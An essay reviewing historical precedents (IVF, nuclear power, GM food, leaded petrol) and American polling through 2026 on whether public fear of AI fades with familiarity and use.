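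Support for nuclear power has since recovered. In March 2025, 61% of Americans favoured the use of nuclear energy, one point below the 2010 record, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found that support for building more plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025.

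People remain less keen on having a reactor nearby. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their own area, down from 63% in 2001. Opposition to AI data centres is now higher, as Gallup found that seven in ten Americans would oppose one in their area.

De Kirby and Nordhaus argue that perceived benefits predict support for nuclear power better than perceived risks do, and that support rises when energy seems scarce. They want more nuclear power and advise its advocates to talk about benefits instead of dismissing risks. But some independent evidence supports their argument. Gallup has found a majority against nuclear energy only once, in 2016, when petrol was cheap. When Pew asked supporters in 2025 for their main reason, 40% said that nuclear power was clean or low-carbon, while only 13% said it was safe.

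Energy scarcity explains the latest rise in support for nuclear energy less well. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about the availability and cost of energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support grew. Climate change and encouragement from politicians in both parties may have mattered more.

Fear of nuclear power probably also faded because people seldom thought about it. De Kirby and Nordhaus conclude that most Americans think about nuclear power only when a pollster asks, and American plants have given them little reason to do so since the 1980s. Many people may have stopped paying attention to the danger without deciding that it was small. If so, another accident could quickly bring the fear back. Governments may also act before opinion recovers. After Fukushima, Germany's government decided to close the country's remaining reactors, and burning coal instead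 caused additional deaths.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

A good safety record has done much less to reduce opposition to genetically modified (GM) food in Europe. In 2010, after more than a decade of GM crops on the world market, 61% of people in the European Union opposed encouraging GM food and 23% supported it, according to the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that the GM foods then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

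Europe's regulation of GM food was among the strictest in the world, but it did not reassure people. The EU approved almost no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004 and made companies label GM food. Shoppers could then avoid it, so supermarkets mostly stopped selling it, and Europeans had little chance to become familiar with it. They do consume meat and milk from animals raised on imported GM feed, but these products need no label, and few people become comfortable with a technology when they don't know it helped produce their food.

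GM soya also reached Europe at a bad time. It arrived in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Ministers had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. When officials said the same about GM food, people had good reason to doubt them, even though the officials were right this time.

But distrust is only part of the explanation. George Gaskell and colleagues argued in *GM Foods and the Misperception of Risk Perception* (2004) that many Europeans rejected GM food mainly because they saw no benefit in it, and less because they thought it was risky. The first GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects, but shoppers could not taste a difference or see much of a saving. Insulin from genetically modified bacteria relies on similar technology, but it has an obvious benefit for diabetics, who have injected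 it since the 1980s with little public resistance.

Opposition to GM food has probably become less prominent since the 1990s. When the EU's food safety agency asked Europeans in 2019 to choose their main worries from a list, 27% chose GM ingredients, well behind residues of antibiotics and hormones in meat. Some of the other 73% may still not want to eat GM food, since people can forget about something that shops do not sell.

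### Asbestos, leaded petrol and other missing cases

IVF, nuclear power and GM food ended up with very different levels of public acceptance, which is hard to tell from the usual lists of inventions that people feared and then accepted. These lists cannot show how often such fears are mistaken, because they leave out the inventions that deserved the fear. If people had feared forty inventions and been right about ten, a list of the other thirty would make fear look mistaken every time.

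Asbestos is one of the missing cases. A British factory inspector reported in 1898 that its dust was damaging workers' health, but Britain did not ban the last type until 1999. Asbestos resisted fire, cost little and was in millions of buildings, so people had become familiar with it. It still kills thousands of people in Britain each year.

Leaded petrol is a worse case for the reassurance claim, because the public's fear faded while the danger remained. In 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning after making tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Newspapers called it "loony gas", and New York City banned it. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated for several months and reported in 1926 that it had found no good grounds for a ban. Drivers got smoother engines and forgot the scare. Lead from their exhausts damaged children's brains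 for the next half century, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

Drivers grew comfortable with leaded petrol because it had a real benefit and officials had investigated it, as the reassurance claim predicts, but their confidence was undeserved. In 1950, someone could have listed it among the inventions that people had foolishly feared and then learned to accept.

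The car is a poor example of a groundless fear, since road crashes kill more than a million people a year. People accepted it because it was so useful, though not everyone thinks the benefits outweighed the harm. In *They Watch and Wonder* (La Porte and Metlay, 1973), 73% of 980 Californians said the car had changed life for the better and 16% said for the worse. The paper also combined their views of the car, household appliances, automated factories, atomic weapons and the space programme into one measure, on which 30% of the poorest group thought technology had made life worse, compared with 13% of the richest. A technology can therefore look fully accepted while people who gain less from it still have doubts.

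Fear can also lead people to make an invention safe. Passengers were right to be nervous about elevators without safety brakes, and their nervousness gave Otis a market for the brake he invented. If engineers respond to worry about a machine by improving it, and people then stop worrying, the original worry was useful rather than mistaken. We can't tell useful fears from mistaken ones just by listing inventions that people came to accept.

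### Worries that move to the next invention

Fear of a technology can also fade without anyone finding out whether it was justified. Amy Orben, a psychologist who studies digital technology and young people, describes how this happens in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). In one of her examples, a 1941 study reported that more than half of the children examined were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Few parents today would mind if their children listened to more radio, but many have similar worries about social media.

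In Orben's account, the cycle begins when a new technology becomes popular, especially among children, and adults worry that it is changing them. Politicians respond by asking scientists for evidence. Scientists start almost from the beginning, because they have no general theory of how technologies affect people and can't easily reuse what they learned about the last one. Good evidence takes years, and before it arrives, another technology has become popular and parents, politicians and scientists have turned to that one.

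Orben's account fits worries about children and media better than it fits nuclear power, where the accidents were real and the danger never depended on a new theory. It also gives optimists limited support, because if people stopped worrying about radio because television had arrived, their calm is not evidence that radio was harmless. Radio may have been harmless, but people lost interest before research settled the question.

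The worry that computers will weaken people's thinking has followed a similar path. *The computer and you* (Spinrad, 1965) reported that some scientists who used computers feared their own thinking would suffer, though the heaviest users were the most certain that they would use computers more. Six years later, 55% of Canadians agreed that computers would make people think less. People now say much the same about chatbots, and nobody ever established whether the scientists' fears were right.

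### Which precedent fits advanced AI?

Users can see what they gain from many AI products, an advantage that IVF had and GM food lacked. The history of computers also suggests that people could come to rely on AI long before they stop worrying about jobs or privacy. On this evidence, widespread comfort with AI products is quite likely.

These cases are less useful for predicting whether people will grow comfortable with AI more capable than they are. IVF clinics do much the same thing today as doctors did in 1978, so each healthy child is evidence that the next will be healthy too. But AI companies keep replacing their systems with more capable ones, and people may learn little about a new system from their experience with the old one.

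Even the fading of awe at computers is a doubtful precedent for advanced AI. The thinking machine that impressed Americans in 1963 did not exist, and people probably relaxed as they learned that real computers only followed instructions very fast. They never had to get used to a machine that made its own decisions. Advanced AI would be much closer to what they had imagined, so the old fear could return and be better justified.

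Earlier technologies also left people able to correct their mistakes. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol, and engineers redesigned reactors after accidents. If people lost control of AI more capable than themselves, they might not be able to correct that mistake. Humanity's survival of every technology it has feared is weak evidence against this danger, because nobody would be left to record one that had killed everyone.

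## Has fear of AI faded so far?

Fear of AI has not faded in the United States, which has the best data. Americans were about as worried in mid-2026 as in 2023, and more worried than in 2021. In two of the three main poll series, worry eased for a year or two in between, which could have been the start of the decline that the reassurance claim predicts. Most of that improvement has since disappeared.

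The balance of opinion is also clearly negative. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys from 2026 that asked about AI in different ways, and in each one more people answered negatively than positively. But finding out whether people are growing calmer requires asking the same question of new samples of the same population at different dates. Our World in Data, which published Roser's comparison, has pointed out that such data on AI is rare.

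### Three series of American polls

Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It most recently surveyed 3,488 adults in the last week of June 2026.

Gallup and Bentley University ask each year whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the results of their May 2026 survey of 3,270 adults.

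The polling company YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI might wipe out humanity. In YouGov (2026), 1,099 adult citizens answered this question between 31 March and 2 April.

| Survey | Answer counted | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
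| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (May 2026) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 36% (Dec 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025), 45% (April 2026) |

Concern in Pew's surveys rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has barely moved since. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December survey, so people became more worried during the months when anyone could first try a capable chatbot. A change in Pew's wording can't explain the rise. In 2021 Pew gave people a short definition and asked about AI "computer programs", but the December 2022 survey already used the present question and got almost the same result.

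The polls can't separate people's reaction to chatbots from their reaction to the warnings about AI that came out in the same months. In March 2023, more than a thousand researchers and technologists called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

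Fear eased only in the other two series. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. Concern about extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and December 2024, when MarketingProfs reported YouGov's low of 36%. Nobody has established why. A plausible guess is that people stopped thinking about the warnings of 2023 once the news turned to other topics.

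Part of the fall in YouGov's figures may also come from a change of format. The April 2023 figure came from a three-question poll of 20,810 adults, while the later figures come from much longer surveys of about 1,100 people each. People may answer a question about extinction differently when it follows thirty others about AI.

The later YouGov figures are easier to compare with one another. Each has a margin of error of about four points, so two of them must differ by nearly six points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The rise from 36% to 45% is larger than that, though the last two points of it could be chance. Gallup's eight-point rise between 2025 and 2026 is also too large to be chance in samples of its size. Pew's dip from 52% to 50% and back could be chance, so its series shows a plateau since 2023.

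Opinion did not worsen on every measure. In YouGov (2025), the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% the following June. By April 2026 it was 46%, and the share who expected a positive effect had risen from 26% to 31%. The share of Americans with little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information rose from 43% in March 2025 to 50% in June, then fell to 45% in April 2026. Some of these changes are within the margin of error, but they suggest that people can become a little more comfortable with AI products while remaining just as worried about what AI might eventually do.

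Gallup's results are similar. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%. Compared with 2023, fewer people said that AI was worse than a person at driving a car or giving financial or medical advice. Most of this shift seems to have been toward thinking AI was about as good as a person, since the share who thought it better hardly changed. Americans therefore came to see AI as more familiar and more capable without liking it any better. One would expect this if new abilities create fears as fast as benefits remove old ones, but a few national averages can't prove that explanation.

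The 2026 reversal in Gallup's data was steepest among adults under 30, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes a similar rise in wariness in Pew's data. One would not expect young adults to find AI strange.

### Before ChatGPT

The main American series begin in 2021 or later, so they would not show a long decline in fear that ended just before they began. Older evidence shows no sign of such a decline.

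Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied *New York Times* coverage of AI from 1986 to 2016 for *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Horvitz is the Microsoft researcher who had said in 2015 that he did not expect people to lose control of AI. They paid online workers to judge how optimistic paragraphs about AI were and which hopes and fears they expressed. The coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, but it grew sharply after 2009, and worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs became more common in the later years.

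Surveys are a more direct guide to public opinion than newspaper articles, because journalists write about what is new and quote the people who make it. For *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (2019), Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel analysed survey answers from about 80,000 people in 27 European countries. Europeans still viewed robots positively overall in 2017, but less so than in 2012, and they had become less favourable towards robots at work in particular. According to the European Commission's reports on these surveys, the share with a positive view fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014 and 61% in 2017, though the last figure is not strictly comparable because by then the question covered "robots and artificial intelligence".

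Fear of extinction from AI was also growing before most people had used a chatbot. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. When Monmouth repeated the question in early 2023, 55% were. ChatGPT was then about two months old, so it may have caused part of the increase.

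Most of these questions are about robots or AI in general. The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by a research group called the Sentience Institute, comes closer to asking how people would feel about living with AI more capable than they are. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, reports that in 2023, 63% of Americans supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as pain. Support for banning sentient AI had risen since the first survey in 2021. Surveys that ask people whether they agree with a proposal tend to overstate support for it, so the true level may be lower, but this bias should affect both years about equally.

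### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, then said he personally put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged the company's current models low-risk. Public attention to the subject surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken".

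No disaster had happened. The warnings were unusual because they came from people who had worked on the systems, and whose employers would have benefited from the public staying calm. Most people have to take the safety of AI on trust, so a warning from an insider may frighten them more than the same warning from an outside critic.

Pollsters quickly began surveying the public. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, and were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs. In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* during the week of the warnings.

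The most detailed results came at the end of the month, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of the American adults surveyed, 38% were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm.

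Only 3% of them had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21% had some, while 29% had not much and 45% had none. Thirty percent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Of all adults, 91% thought it important for the country to set up guardrails for AI. And 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% opposed it. The students in Slovic's nuclear study were also reassured most by outsiders' power over the plant. But people who support a safety rule may still be afraid after the government adopts it.

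Quinnipiac's own data suggest that the warnings did not cause the result on at least one of these questions. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, and opinion was practically the same six months later. Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure for concern about human survival, so the 73% may be a jump or may be what people would have said in the spring.

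YouGov has better evidence of growing fear, but not of a sudden change in September. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because the parties had begun to separate before then and before the resignations. Pew found in June that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

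YouGov described concern as rising quickly in its poll of 18–21 September (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The warnings probably frightened some people, but they can't have caused the main reversal in the American data, because concern about extinction had already climbed back to 45% by April, and Gallup's figure for harm to 39% by May.

It is too early to tell whether any further rise has lasted. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". Americans were uneasy a few weeks after the warnings. To find out whether they were more uneasy than in the summer, and whether they still are, pollsters would have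 to repeat the questions that Pew, Gallup and YouGov have been asking for years.

### How the question changes the answer

Much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% probably comes from differences in the questions rather than a sharp rise in fear between April and September, even though both polls seem to measure fear of extinction.

YouGov let people answer "not sure", and 18% did, while nearly all of Quinnipiac's respondents took a side. If YouGov's undecided respondents had split like the rest, its figure would have been about 54%. Quinnipiac also asked a milder question, whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. Someone can be concerned about a potential threat without expecting AI to end the human race.

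Offering a middle answer matters just as much in questions about AI in general. In 2026, 37% of people chose it in Pew's survey and 52% in Gallup's, and only 9% gave a positive view in each. Quinnipiac's March survey offered no middle answer, and 34% were positive. Roser observes that wording changes the size of the groups but not which side is larger. A writer could therefore accurately quote Pew to suggest that almost no Americans are enthusiastic, or Quinnipiac to suggest that a large minority are content.

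Answers that use the word "concerned" are also hard to interpret. Two people who both think extinction very unlikely may answer differently, one saying she is very concerned because it would be so terrible, the other that he is not concerned because he doesn't expect it to happen. Concern is also not the same as fear. When YouGov let people choose any number of words for their feelings about advances in AI in April 2026, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned", but only 23% chose "scared", the same share as chose "hopeful". This suggests that many of the people whom pollsters count as worried are wary rather than frightened.

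People also tend to express concern about almost any disaster a pollster names. In 2023, 44% of Americans told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion. When another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" instead of AI, 41% were concerned that one would end the human race. Since AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as the 45% who were concerned about AI. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that many people are answering from a general unease about the future, whichever technology the question mentions.

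YouGov's figures also need caution because its respondents sign up for its panel themselves, whereas Pew and Gallup recruit theirs at random. Roser left such opt-in polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased. In his example, 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a random sample. If the bias stays the same from year to year, YouGov's series can still show whether concern is rising, even if it gets the level of concern wrong.

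### Worried when asked

Fear of AI is low in salience, which is how much an issue is on people's minds, as distinct from what they say when asked about it.

In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 Americans a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them pick up to three as the most likely. Robots or AI came fifth at 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Two months earlier, 43% had been concerned about AI ending the human race. Both results can be true, because a person can worry about AI and still think other causes are more likely.

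The gap is even wider in politics. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among those who considered extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not put AI in their top two.

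The title is unfair to these voters. They may leave AI off the list because they see no way to affect it by voting, because they expect the danger to arrive long after the next election, or because they can't pay this month's rent. Some may also have called extinction likely without much thought, and would answer differently after a week's reflection. Jain's figures don't show which explanation is right.

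Many Americans may think about the danger from AI only when a pollster brings it up, as they do with nuclear power. If so, they would feel comfortable from day to day, as Altman observed, but still give worried answers in surveys. The level of concern in Pew's data could therefore hold steady whether people were thinking about AI more or less over time.

It may also explain why the September warnings had so little effect on Quinnipiac's repeated question. People who already thought AI would do more harm than good would have given the same answer even if the warnings had made them think about AI more often. To detect that change, pollsters would need to regularly ask people to name the country's biggest problems in their own words, without mentioning AI first.

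### What are people afraid of?

People who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI may be thinking about their jobs, their children's homework, fake videos or the end of the world. If most of them are thinking about jobs, a rise in concern is poor evidence that they fear AI itself, and better control over AI systems would do little to calm them.

Fear about jobs has grown. Pew found that the share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Gallup asked about the next 10 years and found a rise from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a larger increase, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

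People are much calmer about their own jobs. In five YouGov surveys between July 2023 and April 2026, the share of American workers concerned that AI would eliminate their job or reduce their hours or pay stayed between 34% and 36%, even as AI progressed rapidly. So workers have become more pessimistic about everyone's prospects but not about their own, perhaps because they learn about the national labour market from the news and about their own job from experience. In April 2026, only 2% of Americans said they had lost work or pay because of AI.

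Misuse is another large part of the fear. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous AI agents doing so, while 33% were more concerned about the agents. In YouGov's April survey, 63% were very concerned about misleading video and audio fakes, 56% about political propaganda and 54% about the loss of privacy, compared with 18% about the end of the human race.

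Even so, many people fear losing control of AI. A third of the country is more worried about AI agents than about human criminals and governments. In the same YouGov list, 57% were very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", second only to fakes and ahead of the loss of jobs. People may find it easier to worry about a bank or a hospital leaving decisions to software than about a machine that destroys mankind, although both are worries about control.

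The rise in concern since 2024 can't be entirely about jobs or misuse either. The share of Americans who told YouGov they were worried about the end of the human race rose by nine points in sixteen months, and someone who fears losing their job has little reason to report that worry.

All these answers also depend on what people believe AI can do, and many Americans do not expect it to become much more capable. In April 2026, YouGov found that 54% thought AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so, while 27% thought this unlikely and 19% were not sure. Asked how AI compared with professionals at scientific research, 26% said it was better now and 28% said it would be better in ten years. For creating software, the figures were 34% and 37%. People who expect so little change have had no reason to consider whether they could live comfortably with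 AI more capable than they are, so their present worry is weak evidence of how they would react to it.

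## Does using AI make people less afraid of it?

People who use AI regularly think much better of it than people who don't. But Americans as a whole are about as worried about AI as they were in 2023, even though more of them now use it. One likely reason is that people who already liked AI started using it first. Using a chatbot or riding in a driverless car seems to make people more comfortable with that product, but there is much less evidence that it makes them less afraid of AI in general.

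### Users and non-users

In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans what effect they expected AI to have on society. Among regular users, 39% expected a positive effect and 26% a negative one. Among people who had used AI but not regularly, 14% expected a positive effect and 51% a negative one. At least 60% of people who had never used AI expected a negative effect, and it made almost no difference whether they had seen someone else use it.

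Only 22% of Americans were regular users, while 43% had used AI without making a habit of it. Trying AI is therefore not enough to win most people over. Some of that 43% may have disliked it from the start, and others may have been disappointed and stopped.

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 American adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July (*Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report*, 2026). It defined heavy users as people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users as those who had used it less often. In the second survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years, compared with 14% of light users and 9% of non-users.

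The gap between users and non-users depends greatly on which effect of AI they are judging.

| Expected effect of AI over ten years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for medical research (Feb–March) | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Positive for education and skills (June–July) | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Negative for jobs (June–July) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security (June–July) | 68% | 69% | 69% |

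In the experiments on nuclear power and food preservatives, people who learned of a technology's benefits often came to see less danger in it. Heavy users of AI expect far more good from it in medicine and education than other people do, but they are just as pessimistic as everyone else about jobs and privacy, their two largest worries. They worry somewhat less about children's safety online, but they oppose new data centres in their area almost as often as non-users do.

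Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, report that American workers who use generative AI at work and those who don't both see, on average, a 20% chance of losing their job to it within two years.

### Why more use need not mean a calmer country

Users can be much more favourable to AI than non-users while national opinion stays the same. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people in a town like AI. At first, only 20 people use it, and 16 of them like it. Of the 80 who don't use it, 24 like it. So 80% of users are favourable, compared with 30% of non-users.

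Over the next year, 40 more people start using AI. Twenty of them already liked it, and the other 20 dislike it but need it for work or school. The town now has 60 users, of whom 36 like AI (60%), and 40 non-users, of whom four like it (10%). Use has tripled and users are still far more favourable than non-users, but the town still has only 40 people who like AI, because nobody has changed their mind. The share who like AI has even fallen in both groups, because the new users were less favourable than the first users but more favourable than the people who still don't use it.

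Using AI could also change people's attitudes without changing the town's total. If ten of the reluctant newcomers came to like AI after using it, while news of layoffs turned ten other people against it, the total would still be 40.

The Annenberg surveys may include a real case of people moving between usage groups. Between the spring and summer of 2026, the share of Americans who said they used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. The share of heavy users who were positive about AI's effect on the country rose from 23% to 29%, while the share of non-users who were negative rose from 46% to 54%. National opinion hardly changed. Lukewarm users may have cut back, leaving a larger share of enthusiasts among the heavy users, though changes of this size in such small groups could also be chance.

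Americans' use of AI and their pessimism about it have grown together. Quinnipiac University polls found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. If using AI reassured people, the effect was too weak to offset whatever else was making them pessimistic.

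### Why are young adults turning against AI?

Recent polling of young adults is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity removes fear. In YouGov's March poll, 73% of Americans under 30 had used AI, compared with 52% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults were also the least worried age group until recently, as we would expect if using AI reduced fear, but McClain and Park's breakdown of Pew's figures by age shows how this changed.

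| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

*Share of Americans more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life.*

Most of the rise in concern among older people came between 2022 and 2023. Young adults' concern kept growing, and in 2026 a majority of them were more concerned than excited for the first time. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

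Among people aged 50 to 64, by contrast, concern has fallen by 12 points since 2023, which is the best sign in these data that fear can fade. But only 8% were more excited than concerned in 2026, about the same as in 2023. Most of those who stopped being mainly concerned now feel equally concerned and excited.

The annual survey by Gallup and Bentley University found an even faster change among young adults. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In two years, only about a sixth of this group turns 30 and is replaced by new 18-year-olds. Even if every newcomer thought AI did more harm than good and nobody who left had thought so, this turnover would explain only about 17 points of the 20-point rise. So at least some young adults must have changed their minds, and they probably account for most of the rise.

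Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), produced with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, found that young Americans had become angrier and less hopeful about AI over the previous year, but not more fearful. The survey covered more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29. Only 22% said AI made them excited, down 14 points in a year, and 18% said it made them hopeful, down nine. Anger rose nine points to 31%, while anxiety stayed at about 42%.

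As usual, users felt better about AI than non-users: 44% of young people who used it daily were excited and 28% anxious, compared with 4% and 60% of those who never used it. But the share of daily users who were excited had fallen by 18 percentage points in a year, and the share who were hopeful had fallen by 11. The share of young people using AI daily had hardly changed, so an influx of reluctant users can't easily explain these drops. Many daily users probably liked AI less after another year of using it, although their anxiety and anger did not clearly increase.

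Young people may be losing enthusiasm partly because they see less benefit. The share who agreed that AI helps people get work done faster fell by ten points to 56%, and 80% thought relying on AI tools was at least somewhat likely to make learning harder for them. This fits the prediction that benefits reduce fear, but it means that people can come to see less benefit in a product as they use it. Worry about jobs is probably another cause. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and people at the start of their careers have the most to lose if companies hire fewer beginners.

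In an earlier survey described in Axios' *AI users see brighter job futures, study says* (2025), 55% of young Americans saw AI as a threat to their careers. Regular users were more optimistic, but the study does not show whether using AI made them more hopeful.

### Studies that follow people over time

Researchers can test whether using AI changes people's minds by surveying the same people more than once, or by randomly choosing some of them to use it. Repeated surveys show who changed their mind, but not why. Random assignment can also show whether using AI caused the change, because the groups liked AI about equally beforehand.

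Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, four months apart. On average, their expectations of AI's effect on the country did not change significantly. Neither experience with AI nor the plentiful news about it seems to have moved people much in one direction, though four months is a short time for experience to change someone's mind.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), a panel study, followed 114 people for over a year. They reported becoming more dependent on AI, while both their positive and negative attitudes towards it weakened. This resembles Altman's description of wonders becoming routine more than it resembles people being won over. The sample is too small to assume the same is happening to the public.

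People can also come to trust AI more in one respect and less in another. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed participants in three waves. Over time, they considered AI more reliable but became less convinced that their data was safe with it. They may have learned from experience that the answers were usually good, but they could not see what the company did with their questions. People had similar doubts about home computers.

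Studies of chatbots mostly find that people grow to like the one they use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session and felt closer to it, whichever version they used. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) compared people who actively used a chatbot for five weeks with people who carried on as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more among the active users, and satisfaction with AI by 11 points more.

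Experiments suggest that using AI can cause some of this change. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers asked them immediately afterwards, so the preference may have been brief. To check whether it lasted, they ran a further study with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI every day for a month.

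But people can like a chatbot and still fear AI. The most relevant study, *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025), found that using a chatbot for the first time could change people's immediate attitudes but did not affect their hope about AI's potential for society. Months of use might have more effect than a first conversation. Still, the result fits the Annenberg data, in which heavy users see more benefits but worry just as much about jobs and privacy.

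### Does knowing more about AI help?

People who pay attention to AI seem to find more to worry about and more to hope for. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Those who claimed to know a great deal were also more likely to be at least somewhat excited about AI (44% compared with 12%). Companies and governments often hope that people will fear AI less once they understand it, but these results don't support that.

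Michael Horowitz and colleagues found mixed effects in *Adopting AI: how familiarity breeds both trust and contempt* (2024). They analysed surveys of American adults from 2018 and 2020 about driverless cars, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. People who were more familiar with AI were more likely to support all of these uses except weapons. But people were less willing to let AI do things in their own lives, especially tasks they already knew how to do. An experienced driver, for example, may accept AI for cyber defence but not for driving.

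Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel came to a nearly opposite conclusion in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025). People who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. They were more likely to find it magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. AI seemed less magical to people once they understood how it worked.

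The two results conflict less than they seem to. Tully's team tested what people knew about AI, whereas many surveys ask people how much they think they know. The team also measured willingness to use AI, and people can be willing to use it while fearing it. People who knew less were more willing, and differences in how much they feared AI's effect on humanity did not explain why. Teaching people about AI could therefore make them use it less without making them less afraid.

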